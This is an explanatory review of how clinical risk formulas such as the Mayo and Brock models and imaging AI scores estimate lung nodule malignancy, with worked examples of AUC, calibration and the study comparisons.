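# Clinical risk models and imaging AI for lung nodules: how they are compared and combined

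## Lung nodules, the decisions they call for, and how risk scores are judged

A pulmonary nodule is a rounded spot in the lung, up to 30 mm across, seen on a chest scan. Doctors call anything larger a mass. Some nodules are early lung cancers, but most are benign, such as scars from old infections, small lymph nodes, or hamartomas, which are harmless lumps of disordered tissue. If a nodule looks neither clearly benign nor clearly cancerous on a computed tomography (CT) scan, doctors call it an indeterminate pulmonary nodule. They then have to choose whether to watch it, test it further or remove it, depending on how likely it is to be cancer. Since the 1990s, doctors have been able to estimate this probability with a published formula, and in recent years they have also been able to buy software that computes a score from the scan itself. Researchers still disagree about which gives the better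 estimate and how much using both helps.

Radiologists also sort nodules by density. A solid nodule hides the blood vessels behind it. A ground-glass nodule looks like a haze, with the vessels still visible through it, and a part-solid nodule has both solid and ground-glass areas. Density affects the risk of cancer and how fast a cancer grows.

### How doctors find nodules, and how few are cancer

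Some nodules turn up in screening, which means scanning people who have no symptoms but a high risk of lung cancer. In the United States, people aged 50 to 80 qualify for yearly low-dose CT if they have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and still smoke or quit within the past 15. Fewer than one in five eligible Americans is up to date with screening, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors. Other nodules are incidental, meaning they appear on a scan ordered for another reason. By the usual American figures, which the same review gives, nodules appear on about a quarter of chest CTs, some 1.6 million a year, and about 5% are cancer. The numbers have been rising as doctors order more scans. In two large Dutch hospitals, the share of patients with a new nodule rose from 9% in 2010 to 17% in 2017, according to *Pulmonary nodules*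 (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The 5% is an average over very different groups of people. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), the large American trial that established CT screening, 24.2% of the low-dose scans were positive, and about 3.6% of those positives were cancer. Ye and colleagues also cite health check-ups in Japan and Korea, where 26% and 35% of people had nodules and fewer than one person in 200 had lung cancer. *Pulmonary Nodules*, a review for family doctors, reports nodules in about 27% of people in screening programs and cancer in 1.1%. Cancer is much more common among patients at specialist clinics. Heideman, Kammer and colleagues (2024), in *The Lung Cancer Prediction Model “Stress Test”*, followed 322 nodules that doctors at one American hospital had sent for biopsy, and 57% were cancer. How common cancer is in a group, called the prevalence, affects nearly every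 number researchers use to judge a risk score.

### The workup, from repeat CT to surgery

A doctor first looks for earlier scans. A solid nodule that has not changed in 18 to 24 months is probably benign. Certain patterns of calcium, or visible fat, also show that a nodule is benign without further tests.

If it is still unclear whether a small nodule is cancer, the next step is usually another CT after some months. For a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm, *Navigating pulmonary nodules* advises a scan at 6 to 12 months and a second at 18 to 24 months. Below 6 mm, only patients with risk factors need a follow-up scan. The reader is looking for growth, which is hard to measure. A solid cancer typically doubles its volume in 400 days or fewer, but a sphere that doubles in volume gains only 26% in diameter, so an 8 mm nodule becomes a 10 mm one. When readers measure by hand, a change is reliable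 only if it is at least about 1.5 mm. Long (2026), in *What Is the Magnitude of the Risk of Malignancy*, re-examined the NLST scans and found that nodules that were new or growing on follow-up were strongly associated with cancer.

How often to rescan small nodules is less settled than the schedules suggest. The Watch the Spot trial compared more and less intensive schedules in 34,686 people with nodules of up to 15 mm (*Baseline Characteristics of Participants and Pulmonary Nodules in the Watch the Spot Trial*). About 1.5% of the nodules were cancer. On ReachMD's *Clinical Updates in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, the pulmonologist Adam Fox, summarizing results from a 2025 conference, said that the less intensive schedule was noninferior, meaning that its outcomes were not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. But a December 2026 summary, *Less intensive follow-up of small pulmonary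 nodules does not significantly increase risk* (Ryu, 2026), describes a trial, apparently the same one, in which less intensive follow-up did not show noninferiority. Ryu's summary also reports no significant increase in risk. Together, these two results mean that the trial found no clear harm from less intensive follow-up but could not rule out harm greater than the margin.

For larger nodules, generally those of 8 mm and up, doctors consider a positron emission tomography (PET) scan. The patient receives an injection of weakly radioactive sugar, and tissue that takes up a lot of it shows up bright. Most cancers do, and so do many infections. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted risk stratification of indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (Godfrey, Leech and colleagues, 2026) models the whole workup using figures from earlier studies, in which 89% of malignant nodules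 and 23% of benign ones are bright on PET. False alarms are more frequent where fungal lung infections are common, and for such regions the model allows the share of benign nodules that PET correctly clears to fall to 49%. PET also misses some cancers, especially those smaller than 8 mm and those that are not solid.

A biopsy takes a piece of the nodule for a pathologist to examine. The doctor can pass a needle through the chest wall under CT guidance, or use navigational bronchoscopy, which steers a thin instrument down the airways while the patient is under general anesthesia. Doctors used to expect a needle biopsy to give a diagnosis about 90% of the time, but in the VERITAS trial, which randomized patients between the two methods, both were 70 to 80% accurate. Bronchoscopy caused fewer complications, mainly because fewer patients had a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and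 the lung partly collapses.

A biopsy often fails to prove that a nodule is benign. Godfrey and colleagues assume that it yields a definite diagnosis in 92% of cancers but only 56% of benign nodules. After an inconclusive result, the doctor must again choose between waiting longer and operating.

Surgery is the last step, but a patient with a very suspicious nodule can go straight to it. The surgeon cuts out a wedge of lung containing the nodule, and a pathologist examines it while the patient is still under anesthesia. If it is cancer, the surgeon removes the whole lobe in the same operation.

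Doctors may delay treating a cancer or operate on a nodule that turns out to be benign. During a delay the cancer may spread, and five-year survival is about 65% for early-stage lung cancer but 10% for late-stage. The average harm from a delay is smaller than that difference suggests, because most patients lose little, though a few are harmed severely. In the inputs that Godfrey and colleagues use, a delay lowers the share of operable cancers still at stage I from 75% to 72%, and 4% of cancers become inoperable. An estimated 10 to 15% of lung operations for suspected cancer remove benign tissue, and about 0.8% of patients die after a wedge resection and 2.2% after the removal of a lobe. Biopsies of benign lesions are also expensive, making up as much as 40% of the total cost of lung cancer workup in an analysis cited by Heideman and colleagues.

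### The thresholds that steer the workup

Guidelines divide nodules into a few bands by their chance of cancer. The American College of Chest Physicians' *Evaluation Of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules* (2013) recommends repeat CT for a nodule with less than a 5% chance of cancer, a PET scan or biopsy for one between 5% and 65%, and surgery for one above 65% if the patient is fit for it.

The British guideline, *BTS Guidelines for the Investigation and Management of Pulmonary Nodules* (Callister, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015), sets risk thresholds of 10% and 70% and names the formulas for estimating risk. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, outlines a pathway in which doctors discharge patients whose solid nodules are under 5 mm and estimate risk with the Brock model and then the Herder model, which adds the PET result. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* gives 10% and 70% as the boundaries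 between the Herder model's risk bands.

The small gap between the two guidelines changes the care some patients receive. Someone with a 7% risk would go for a PET scan or biopsy under the American bands and wait for another CT under the British ones. Someone with a 67% risk would go to surgery under the American bands and have a biopsy first under the British ones.

Neither guideline appears to have been replaced by late 2026. Patel and Bade's *Subsolid pulmonary nodules*, published in the American college's magazine in August 2026, still cites the 2013 document for its advice on nodules. The British Thoracic Society's *Lung Cancer & Pulmonary Nodules* page listed its nodule guideline and risk calculator in May 2026, with no replacement for either. Patel and Bade also cite studies in which only 38 to 55% of patients with nodules received care that matched a guideline.

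### Two kinds of score

A clinical risk model is a published formula that uses facts about the patient, such as age and smoking history, and a reader's description of the nodule to estimate the probability of cancer. The description includes features such as the nodule's diameter, whether it is in an upper lobe, and whether its edge has spikes (spiculation). The best known are the Mayo model, built on nodules found by chance, and the Brock model, built on nodules found through screening. Anyone can use them free of charge and check the arithmetic. Their accuracy depends on the reader's description, and two readers may describe the same nodule differently.

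Imaging AI computes a cancer score from the CT image. Its developers train the software, usually a neural network, on scans of nodules with known diagnoses, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter or judge whether an edge is spiky. The product that appears most often in this literature is the Lung Cancer Prediction (LCP) score, sold by the British company Optellum. US regulators have cleared it, and since July 2022 Medicare has been able to pay for it, at about $600 to $700 a scan. The main argument for combining the AI score with clinical facts in one model is that an image does not directly show how long someone smoked or whether a parent had lung cancer.

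### Measuring a score

Papers on these tools report half a dozen measures of performance, and a score can do well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, two models, A and B, each estimate the probability of cancer for the same ten nodules, four of which turn out to be cancer.

| Nodule | True diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | Cancer | 35% | 75% |
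| 3 | Cancer | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | Cancer | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | Benign | 18% | 75% |
| 6 | Benign | 4% | 25% |
| 7 | Benign | 4% | 25% |
| 8 | Benign | 3% | 25% |
| 9 | Benign | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | Benign | 1% | 2% |

**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks cancers above benign nodules. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign nodule. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To calculate it by hand, we pair every cancer with every benign nodule, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here, and count the pairs in which the cancer scores higher, with each tie counting as half. Model A orders every pair correctly except nodule 4 against nodule 5, so its AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. Model B orders 17 pairs correctly and ties on six, so its AUC is 20/24,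 or 0.83. Model A clearly ranks the nodules better, but the AUC depends only on order, so dividing all of Model A's percentages by ten would not change its AUC.

**Sensitivity and specificity** need a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that score above it, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that score below it. At a 5% threshold, every cancer scores above the threshold in both models, so both have a sensitivity of 100%. Model A's specificity is five out of six, or 83%, and Model B's is two out of six, or 33%. At a 65% threshold, Model A's sensitivity is one out of four, or 25%, and Model B's is three out of four, or 75%. Model B also scores one benign nodule above 65%.

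**Predictive values** start from the score instead of the diagnosis, much as a doctor does. The positive predictive value is the share of nodules above the threshold that are cancer, and the negative predictive value is the share below it that are benign. For Model B at a threshold of 65%, these are three out of four (75%) and five out of six (83%). Predictive values change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. If 12 of 240 nodules are cancer, the 5% typical of incidental nodules, Model B would place nine cancers and 38 benign nodules above the threshold, and its positive predictive value would drop from 75% to 19%. A predictive value from a surgical clinic is therefore of little use in a family practice, where a smaller share of nodules are cancer.

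**Calibration** is how closely a model's predicted percentages match the share of nodules that turn out to be cancer. Model B gave four nodules a 25% risk, and one was cancer; it gave another four a 75% risk, and three were cancer. This is as good as calibration can be in so small a group. Model A gave four nodules risks between 15% and 35%, averaging 22%, but three of them were cancer. Its average prediction for all ten nodules was 17%, while 40% were cancer. Model A therefore has less accurate percentages than Model B, even though it ranks the nodules better. This affects treatment because guideline thresholds are percentages: a doctor who followed Model A would send one cancer to surgery, while a doctor who followed Model B would send three. Researchers can often correct poor calibration by recalibration, which adjusts a model's output to fit a new group of patients without changing the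 order of the nodules.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting cancer as 1 and benign as 0. Lower is better. For nodule 2, Model A's difference is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, which squares to 0.42, while Model B's is 0.25, which squares to 0.06. Over the ten nodules, Model A averages 0.19 and Model B 0.15, so Model B scores better even though Model A ranks the nodules better. A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from giving every nodule the same probability, equal to the proportion that are cancer. That baseline is 0.24 for these ten nodules, 40% of which are cancer, and also about 0.24 for the cohort that Heideman and colleagues studied, 57% of which were cancer. In that cohort, the Mayo formula scored 0.23, the Veterans Affairs (VA) formula 0.25 and the Brock formula 0.28, so only Mayo did better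 than the baseline.

**Reclassification** counts how many nodules change risk group when one score replaces another. Suppose a clinic that uses the 5% and 65% lines switches from Model B to Model A. Two of the four cancers (nodules 2 and 4) drop from high risk to intermediate, which is the wrong direction. Four of the six benign nodules (5 to 8) also drop a group, which is the right direction. Many papers summarize these changes with a net reclassification index, which adds the net share of cancers that move up to the net share of benign nodules that move down. Here that is −50% plus 67%, or +17 points. The total is positive even though half the cancers moved toward a slower workup, so the two parts are more informative than their sum.

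Godfrey and colleagues, including a co-author from Optellum, give a real example from a study in which 12 doctors rated nodules with and without the LCP score. With the score, the share of cancers that doctors placed in the high-risk group rose from 47% to 60%, and the share they placed in the low-risk group fell from 10% to 5%. Benign nodules moved less, with the share placed in the low-risk group rising from 50% to 54%. These are group totals, so they don't show how many individual nodules moved the wrong way and were offset by others.

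### How researchers establish the true diagnosis

All of these measures need a correct answer for each nodule, called the reference diagnosis. Heideman and colleagues followed the common rules, counting a nodule as cancer if a pathologist found cancer in tissue from a biopsy or operation. They counted a nodule as benign if tissue or a culture gave a specific explanation, such as a granuloma (a knot of immune cells around an old infection), or if the nodule had not grown after two years. Of their 137 benign nodules, 65 had no specific finding and met the two-year rule by staying stable or shrinking.

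Two years of follow-up is reasonable for a solid nodule but may be too short for a ground-glass one. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* cites an average volume doubling time of 669 days for ground-glass cancers. At that rate, a 6 mm cancer would grow to about 7.7 mm in two years, and this 1.7 mm increase is barely more than the 1.5 mm a reader needs to see to trust that a nodule has grown. The review therefore recommends following persistent ground-glass nodules for up to five years. A study that stops at two years may classify some slow-growing cancers as benign, which would lower the measured accuracy of a risk score that correctly rated them as risky.

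Missing diagnoses are also a problem. Heideman and colleagues dropped only 11 nodules because patients did not complete follow-up. A study that requires a tissue diagnosis would drop far more, nearly all of them nodules that looked too harmless to biopsy or remove. The remaining nodules would be harder to diagnose and more often malignant than those doctors see in an ordinary clinic.

### Why both scores need the same nodules

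A risk score's AUC depends partly on the nodules used to test it. If the benign nodules measure 4 mm and the cancers 25 mm, diameter alone would separate them well. An AUC of 0.90 for an AI in one paper and 0.80 for a formula in another is therefore almost no evidence of which is better. To compare them, both must be tested on the same nodules with the same reference diagnoses.

This rule is easy to break by accident, even within one paper. Heideman and colleagues found AUCs of 0.70 for the Brock and Mayo models, 0.67 for the VA model and 0.77 for the Herder model. But the Herder model needs a PET scan, and only 168 of the 322 nodules had one. Of those 168, 77% were cancer, compared with 57% of all 322. The Herder model's higher AUC may come partly from PET, as expected, and partly from the different set of nodules. A fairer comparison would rescore the other three models on the same 168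 nodules.

Using the same nodules for both scores also changes the statistics. A nodule that is hard for one score tends to be hard for the other, so the two AUCs rise and fall together from sample to sample, and much of the chance variation cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If A and B are the two AUCs, the variance of their difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). A paired test includes the covariance term, which a test that treats the two results as independent leaves out. DeLong's test is the usual paired test for AUCs. Another approach is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data thousands of times and recomputes both AUCs on each.

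For the ten invented nodules, the difference in AUC is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.139 ignoring the pairing and 0.119 accounting for it. Even the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so ten nodules are far too few to show that Model A ranks better. With a few hundred nodules, the covariance term can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Concluding that there is no difference because two confidence intervals overlap ignores this covariance. Heideman and colleagues give an interval for each model but describe no paired test in their methods, so the similar AUCs for the Brock, Mayo and VA models do not establish that the three are equally good. Their 322 nodules also came from 282 patients. Nodules from the same patient share an age and a smoking history, so a careful bootstrap resamples patients, with all their nodules, rather than individual nodules.

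## The case for clinical risk models

Ost and Gould (2012), in *Decision Making in Patients with Pulmonary Nodules*, argued that doctors should first estimate the chance of cancer from the patient's risk factors and the nodule's appearance on CT, then weigh the benefit of surgery if the nodule is cancer against the harm if it is not. A published formula makes that first estimate the same way every time, in any clinic that has a CT report. It is free, can be checked, and uses facts that a scan cannot show, such as an earlier cancer.

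Schroeder, Knoernschild and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance comparison of four published lung cancer prediction models* that British Thoracic Society guidelines support the Brock model and American College of Chest Physicians guidelines endorse the Mayo model. The Mayo model's developers later found it about as accurate as expert clinicians, according to QxMD's online version, *Solitary Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*. That level of accuracy is useful because many patients with a nodule first see a doctor without special expertise in nodules.

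### The Mayo model, worked by hand

Swensen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described their model in *The probability of malignancy in solitary pulmonary nodules* (1997). They studied 629 patients with nodules 4 to 30 mm across, found on chest X-rays between January 1984 and May 1986. They excluded anyone diagnosed with cancer in the previous five years. Of the 629, 23% had cancer, 65% had benign nodules and 12% had no firm diagnosis. They built the model on 419 randomly chosen patients and tested it on the other 210.

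They used logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a weight, adds the weighted facts to a constant to get a total, x, and converts x into a probability between 0 and 1:

P = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Six factors independently predicted cancer, three about the patient and three about the nodule. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reprints their weights. The table shows the calculation for a 65-year-old former smoker with no earlier cancer and a smooth 15 mm nodule in an upper lobe.

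| Input | Weight | This patient | Added to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.8272 | | −6.8272 |
| Age | 0.0391 per year | 65 | 2.5415 |
| Ever smoked | 0.7917 | Yes | 0.7917 |
| Cancer outside the chest, over five years ago | 1.3388 | No | 0 |
| Diameter | 0.1274 per mm | 15 mm | 1.9110 |
| Spiculation | 1.0407 | No | 0 |
| Upper lobe | 0.7838 | Yes | 0.7838 |
| **Total (x)** | | | **−0.7992** |

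Since e to the power −0.7992 is 0.45, the probability is 0.45/1.45, or 31%. If the nodule had a spiky edge (spiculation), x would rise to 0.2415 and the probability to 56%. If the nodule were smooth and the patient had never smoked, the probability would be 17%. Each weight also corresponds to a multiplier on the odds of cancer: 2.8 for spiculation, 2.2 for smoking, 3.8 for an earlier cancer, and 3.6 for ten extra millimeters of diameter.

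Du and colleagues report that the model had an AUC of 0.83 in the patients used to build it and 0.80 in the test group, so it performed almost as well on new patients from the same clinic. Their main objection is that the model is old. Its patients came to one American clinic four decades ago, and radiologists found their nodules on X-rays, which miss many small nodules that CT now detects.

Two later formulas were developed using data from similar patients. The VA model, published in *A clinical model to estimate the pretest probability of lung cancer* (2007), was developed using data from 375 American veterans, 54% of whom had cancer. Most were older men, and all had nodules of at least 7 mm. The model uses only age, nodule diameter, smoking history and years since quitting, so size is the only thing the person reading the scan has to judge.

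The Herder model updates a Mayo-type estimate after a PET scan. It grades uptake on the scan as none, faint, moderate or intense (Susam, Çinkooğlu and colleagues, 2022, *Comparison of Brock University, Mayo Clinic and Herder models for pretest probability*). The model's developers had only 106 patients, all referred to specialists, and Ye and colleagues advise against using it as a first-line model in screening.

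### The Brock model, built for screening

McWilliams and colleagues published the Brock model in 2013 using data from the Pan-Canadian lung screening study, which is why many papers call it the PanCan model. The 1,871 participants had 7,008 nodules. The study found cancer in 5.5% of the participants and about 1.5% of the nodules. All the participants were current or former smokers, so the model does not use smoking as an input.

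The full version uses four facts about the patient (age, sex, emphysema and family history of lung cancer) and five about the nodules (size, density type, upper-lobe location, spiculation and the number of nodules on the scan). A shorter version keeps only sex, size, location and spiculation. McWilliams and colleagues published both versions without spiculation too, for use when the report does not mention it. Later researchers measured nodule size by mean diameter or volume instead of longest diameter.

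Size enters the Brock model in an unusual way. In the full version with spiculation, a nodule d millimeters across adds this amount to x:

−5.3854 × [(d/10)^(−0.5) − 1.5811]

In the Brock model, the amount that nodule size adds to the risk score is zero at 4 mm, rises steeply at first and then levels off. Going from 5 to 10 mm multiplies the odds of cancer by about nine, while going from 20 to 30 mm only doubles them. In the Mayo model, the same steps multiply the odds by 1.9 and 3.6. The Brock curve suits screening because almost all very small nodules are benign, while a 20 mm nodule is already so suspicious that further size adds little.

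The size term also shows why it helps to have a published formula. Du and colleagues print the short Brock equation with the plain diameter instead of the transformed one. As printed, the equation gives larger nodules a lower risk of cancer, and a 10 mm nodule essentially no risk. Anyone who calculates the risk for a single patient will notice the mistake, but a similar mistake inside commercial software would be much harder for a doctor to find.

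*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (Long, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that show how much the patient's details affect the estimated risk of malignancy. A 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer has a single 13 mm part-solid nodule, spiculated and in an upper lobe, and her risk is 62%. A 60-year-old man with neither risk factor and the same nodule has a risk of 26%. Emphysema is visible on a scan, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the gap on the model's scale. The nodule matters even more. If the woman instead had a smooth 8 mm ground-glass nodule lower in the lung, her risk would be 6%.

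Each additional nodule lowers the estimated odds that any one of them is cancer by about 8%. A past infection can leave a dozen scars, whereas an early lung cancer is usually a single growth, so a nodule found among many others is more likely to be a scar. With ten nodules instead of one, the woman's estimated risk would fall from 62% to about 44%.

A cancer may be present among old scars. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* looked back at 130 patients who had persistent nodules before a diagnosis of lung cancer, and 39% had Brock scores under 10%. Of these low scorers, 63% had ten or more nodules, compared with 30% of the others. All 130 patients had cancer, so the study cannot show for how many benign nodules the count term correctly lowers the score. The scores also came from a second scan, while the model was built for the first. Still, a low Brock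 score is less reassuring in someone with many nodules than in someone with one.

### Where the formulas disagree

One fair criticism of clinical risk models is that they can give very different estimates for the same patient. *Development and validation of clinical prediction models to risk stratify patients* (Oke, Pickup and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 70-year-old woman who smokes and has a 4 mm nodule in an upper lobe. Her risk is 0.3% by the Brock model, 12% by the Mayo model and 39% by the VA model. Recalculating from the equations gives the same Mayo and VA figures but about 0.6% for Brock, assuming one smooth solid nodule, no emphysema and no family history. The 0.3% fits a nodule outside the upper lobes. With either Brock figure, the highest estimate is at least 60 times the lowest.

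This example is extreme. The VA researchers studied no nodules under 7 mm, so 39% is an extrapolation, and the British guideline discharges patients with nodules this small without calculating a risk. If the same woman's nodule were 8 mm, about the size at which the British guideline starts using the Brock model, the estimates would be 7%, 18% and 50%. This gap matters more in practice because the guideline calls for another CT at 7% and a PET scan at 10% or more, so a doctor who used the Mayo model by mistake would order a different test.

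The formulas give closer estimates for larger nodules. Assuming one solid nodule, no emphysema and no family history, the Brock model would put the risk for the 65-year-old in the Mayo example at 16% for a man and 25% for a woman. The VA model would put it at 46% for someone who quit smoking ten years ago. All of these estimates, like the Mayo model's 31%, fall in the American guideline's middle band and lead to a PET scan or a biopsy.

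The models disagree partly because their size terms differ and partly because they were built on different patients. A model built on veterans with a 54% cancer rate starts from a much higher baseline risk than one built on screening participants.

### Testing the formulas on the same nodules

*Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules* (González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models on the 2,883 nodules found at participants' first scans in the German Lung Cancer Screening Intervention trial (LUSI). Of these nodules, 32 were cancer. The table gives the AUC for four of the models and compares their average predictions with the observed cancer rate.

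| | AUC | All nodules | Under 5 mm | Over 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cancer rate | | 1.1% | 0.05% | 21% |
| Brock, short version | 0.93 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Brock, full version | 0.94 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Mayo | 0.89 | 7.2% | 5.9% | 29% |
| VA | 0.84 | 22.8% | 20.7% | 49% |

The models differed most clearly in calibration. Both Brock versions predicted close to the right number of cancers, while the Mayo model predicted more than six times too many and the VA model about twenty times too many. Only one of the 1,820 nodules under 5 mm was cancer, yet the Mayo model's average estimate for them was above the American guideline's 5% threshold. The evidence that the models differ in ranking is weaker. With only 32 cancers, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.89 to 0.99 for the full Brock model and 0.82 to 0.97 for Mayo, and González Maldonado and colleagues report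 no paired test comparing the two.

Models developed in screening trials did not always perform well. One from the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial had an AUC of just 0.58, which rose to 0.79 when the researchers dropped the inputs whose definitions or frequency differed between the British and German trials. A model that uses inputs such as "history of lung disease" can fail in a country where doctors record that history differently.

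The Brock model no longer ranked nodules better than the Mayo model in a larger American comparison. Schroeder and colleagues used one nodule from each of 1,353 NLST patients, 122 of whom had cancer. On the 1,083 patients they kept for testing, the Brock and Mayo models both had an AUC of 0.83, and the VA model had 0.77. This test was harder than LUSI's, where nearly two-thirds of the nodules were under 5 mm and almost all of those were benign, so size alone would rank the nodules well. Schroeder and colleagues removed many of the easy cases by using only the largest nodule from patients with several benign ones.

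Schroeder and colleagues also tested how many benign nodules each model could rule out without missing many cancers. They used a separate group of 270 patients to set each model's threshold, aiming for 95% sensitivity. The thresholds were 2% for Brock, 9% for Mayo and 27% for VA, so a "9% risk" means quite different things depending on the model. In the test patients, sensitivity was 90 to 93% for these three models, and specificity was 55% for Brock, 52% for Mayo and 45% for VA. About half of the patients with benign nodules would still have gone on to more tests. The researchers concluded that the models did not usefully reduce false alarms in screening and that doing so would require more complex models.

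A supporter of the Brock model would reply that screening programs use it to decide how soon to scan again, and refer people to a specialist only if their score is high. Australia's national program, which began in July 2025, works this way. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules for the first scan. People with a Brock risk under 1.5% return in two years, those between 1.5% and 6% in one year, those between 6% and 10% in six months, and those between 10% and 30% in three months. At 30% or more, they see a respiratory physician.

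The rules draw on early results from the International Lung Screening Trial, in which doctors managed 4,494 people by their Brock scores. Three-quarters of them, 3,381 people, scored under 1.5%, and only 8 of these (0.2%) were diagnosed with lung cancer within two years. In the high-risk group of 125, 58 were diagnosed. That group also included people whose scans looked suspicious to the radiologist, so the result can't be attributed to the formula alone. The low-risk result is more persuasive, because a free calculation identified people who could wait two years for their next scan.

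The Australian protocol does not use the Brock model for nodules in the airways, unusual cysts, or nodules with clearly benign calcium, fat or the typical look of a lymph node. It also excludes anyone who has an earlier CT for comparison, because the model does not account for growth. In LUSI, none of the eight models was well calibrated on nodules that first appeared after the baseline scan. In a commentary quoted in AuntMinnie's *CT lung screening risk models optimize nodule management*, Marjolein Heuvelmans and Matthijs Oudkerk said that new nodules need separate management. The models also do worse on nodules that doctors have already sent for biopsy, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73 in Susam and colleagues' study at a Turkish hospital.

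### When readers describe the same nodule differently

Errors in measuring a nodule carry over into its calculated risk. Long and colleagues cite a study in which measurements of small lesions varied by as much as 20%, even when the same reader measured scans taken less than 15 minutes apart. For the 65-year-old's 15 mm nodule, an error of 20% either way would put the diameter between 12 and 18 mm and the Mayo risk between 23% and 40%.

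Spiculation causes bigger jumps in estimated risk, because the formulas treat it as either present or absent. If the 65-year-old's nodule were 20 mm across, the Mayo risk would be 46% with a smooth edge and 71% with a spiky one. Under the American guideline, that difference could determine whether the patient has a biopsy or surgery. Trained readers often can't tell whether a nodule is spiculated. The LUSI radiologists recorded the edge as "unclear" for about a fifth of all nodules, both benign and malignant.

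One proposed remedy is to keep the formula but use software to measure and classify the nodule. Long and colleagues tested this with qCT, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai. One neural network finds the nodules, another outlines them, and a third labels each one as solid, part-solid or ground-glass and identifies whether it is spiculated or calcified. These labels and measurements go into the ordinary Brock equation, so a doctor can still check the score by hand, which isn't possible with a score from imaging AI.

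The researchers compared this AI-fed score with a standard Brock score based on NLST radiologists' recorded descriptions. Both scores took age, sex, family history and emphysema from the trial's records. The test group had 478 NLST patients, half with cancer and half with benign nodules, and the comparison used each patient's highest-scoring nodule. The AUC was 0.72 for the AI-fed score and 0.76 for the standard one, with a p-value of 0.053 in a paired test, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The result gives no evidence that the software improved the ranking and suggests, though not conclusively, that the standard score ranked patients better.

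| Risk threshold | Standard: sensitivity | Standard: specificity | AI-fed: sensitivity | AI-fed: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 63% | 83% | 46% |
| 5% | 57% | 82% | 69% | 65% |
| 10% | 40% | 90% | 53% | 77% |

At the 5% threshold, the AI-fed score caught 164 of the 239 cancers, and the standard score caught 136. But the AI-fed score also flagged 83 of the 239 patients with benign nodules, compared with 43 for the standard score. Half of the patients in this group had cancer. At the 3.6% cancer rate among the NLST's positive scans, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean roughly 40 extra false alarms for each additional cancer caught.

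Long and colleagues suggest that the software's higher sensitivity could complement a doctor's own judgment. Another explanation, based on the table, is that the AI-fed scores were generally higher. A clinic that wanted to catch more cancers could keep using the radiologists' descriptions and lower the threshold to 2%, without buying any software. It would then catch 77% of cancers with a specificity of 63%, compared with 69% and 65% for the AI-fed score at 5%.

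The problem most likely comes from the number of nodules. The software found 1,638, while the NLST records listed 821. In the Brock equation, a higher count lowers the score of every nodule, but each extra nodule also gives a patient another chance of a high score. Some of the extra findings may be real nodules that the radiologists missed, and others may be blood vessels or lymph nodes. Nobody went back to the scans to check. Limiting the count used in the equation did not change the results, so the count term itself is probably not the cause. The software also missed six cancers because it dismissed every calcified nodule as benign, although some cancers contain calcium.

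Qure.ai paid for the study and employs three of its six authors. This is not a good reason to doubt the main finding, because the usual worry is that such funding will make a product look better than it is, and Qure.ai's product performed slightly worse than a free formula.

The comparison was demanding for the software, though, because the NLST radiologists were specially trained to read scans in a standard way. Reports from a busy hospital are likely to be less consistent. Long and colleagues also did not measure whether the software describes the same nodule the same way each time, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. LUSI is somewhat encouraging on that point, because the Brock models reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94 there with diameters measured by software, although two radiologists evaluated every scan. Software may therefore be ready to measure nodules for the formula before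 it can be trusted to identify them.

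## The case for letting AI read the scan

Software that fills in the Brock equation still reduces a nodule to a few labels, such as a diameter, a density type, and a yes or no for spikes. Supporters of imaging AI would rather compute a score from the scan itself. They argue mainly that the image contains more information than a reader's description. An edge may be spiky on one side only, or a vessel may bend toward the nodule, and a network can use such details whether or not radiologists have a name for them. British researchers who tested the LCP network suggested that the patient's age and lung damage from smoking may also be visible on the scan, so nobody would need to enter them.

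Supporters also value consistency. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a nodule's edge is spiculated, but the same software gives an image the same score every time.

A doctor can also get an AI score without first collecting the patient's history, which is often incomplete. Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025), in *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, compared the LCP score with the Brock model at a hospital in Heidelberg, Germany. They had no record of family history for 136 of the 297 patients, so they assumed that none of the 136 had a relative with lung cancer. The Brock score was too low for any who did.

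### How a nodule network works

Most of these programs are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. A doctor first marks the nodule, and the software cuts out a block of the scan centered on the mark. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (Venkadesh et al., 2021) describes one such network for screening scans, from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. A diagram in Medical Xpress' *AI predicts lung cancer risk* (2021) shows its steps.

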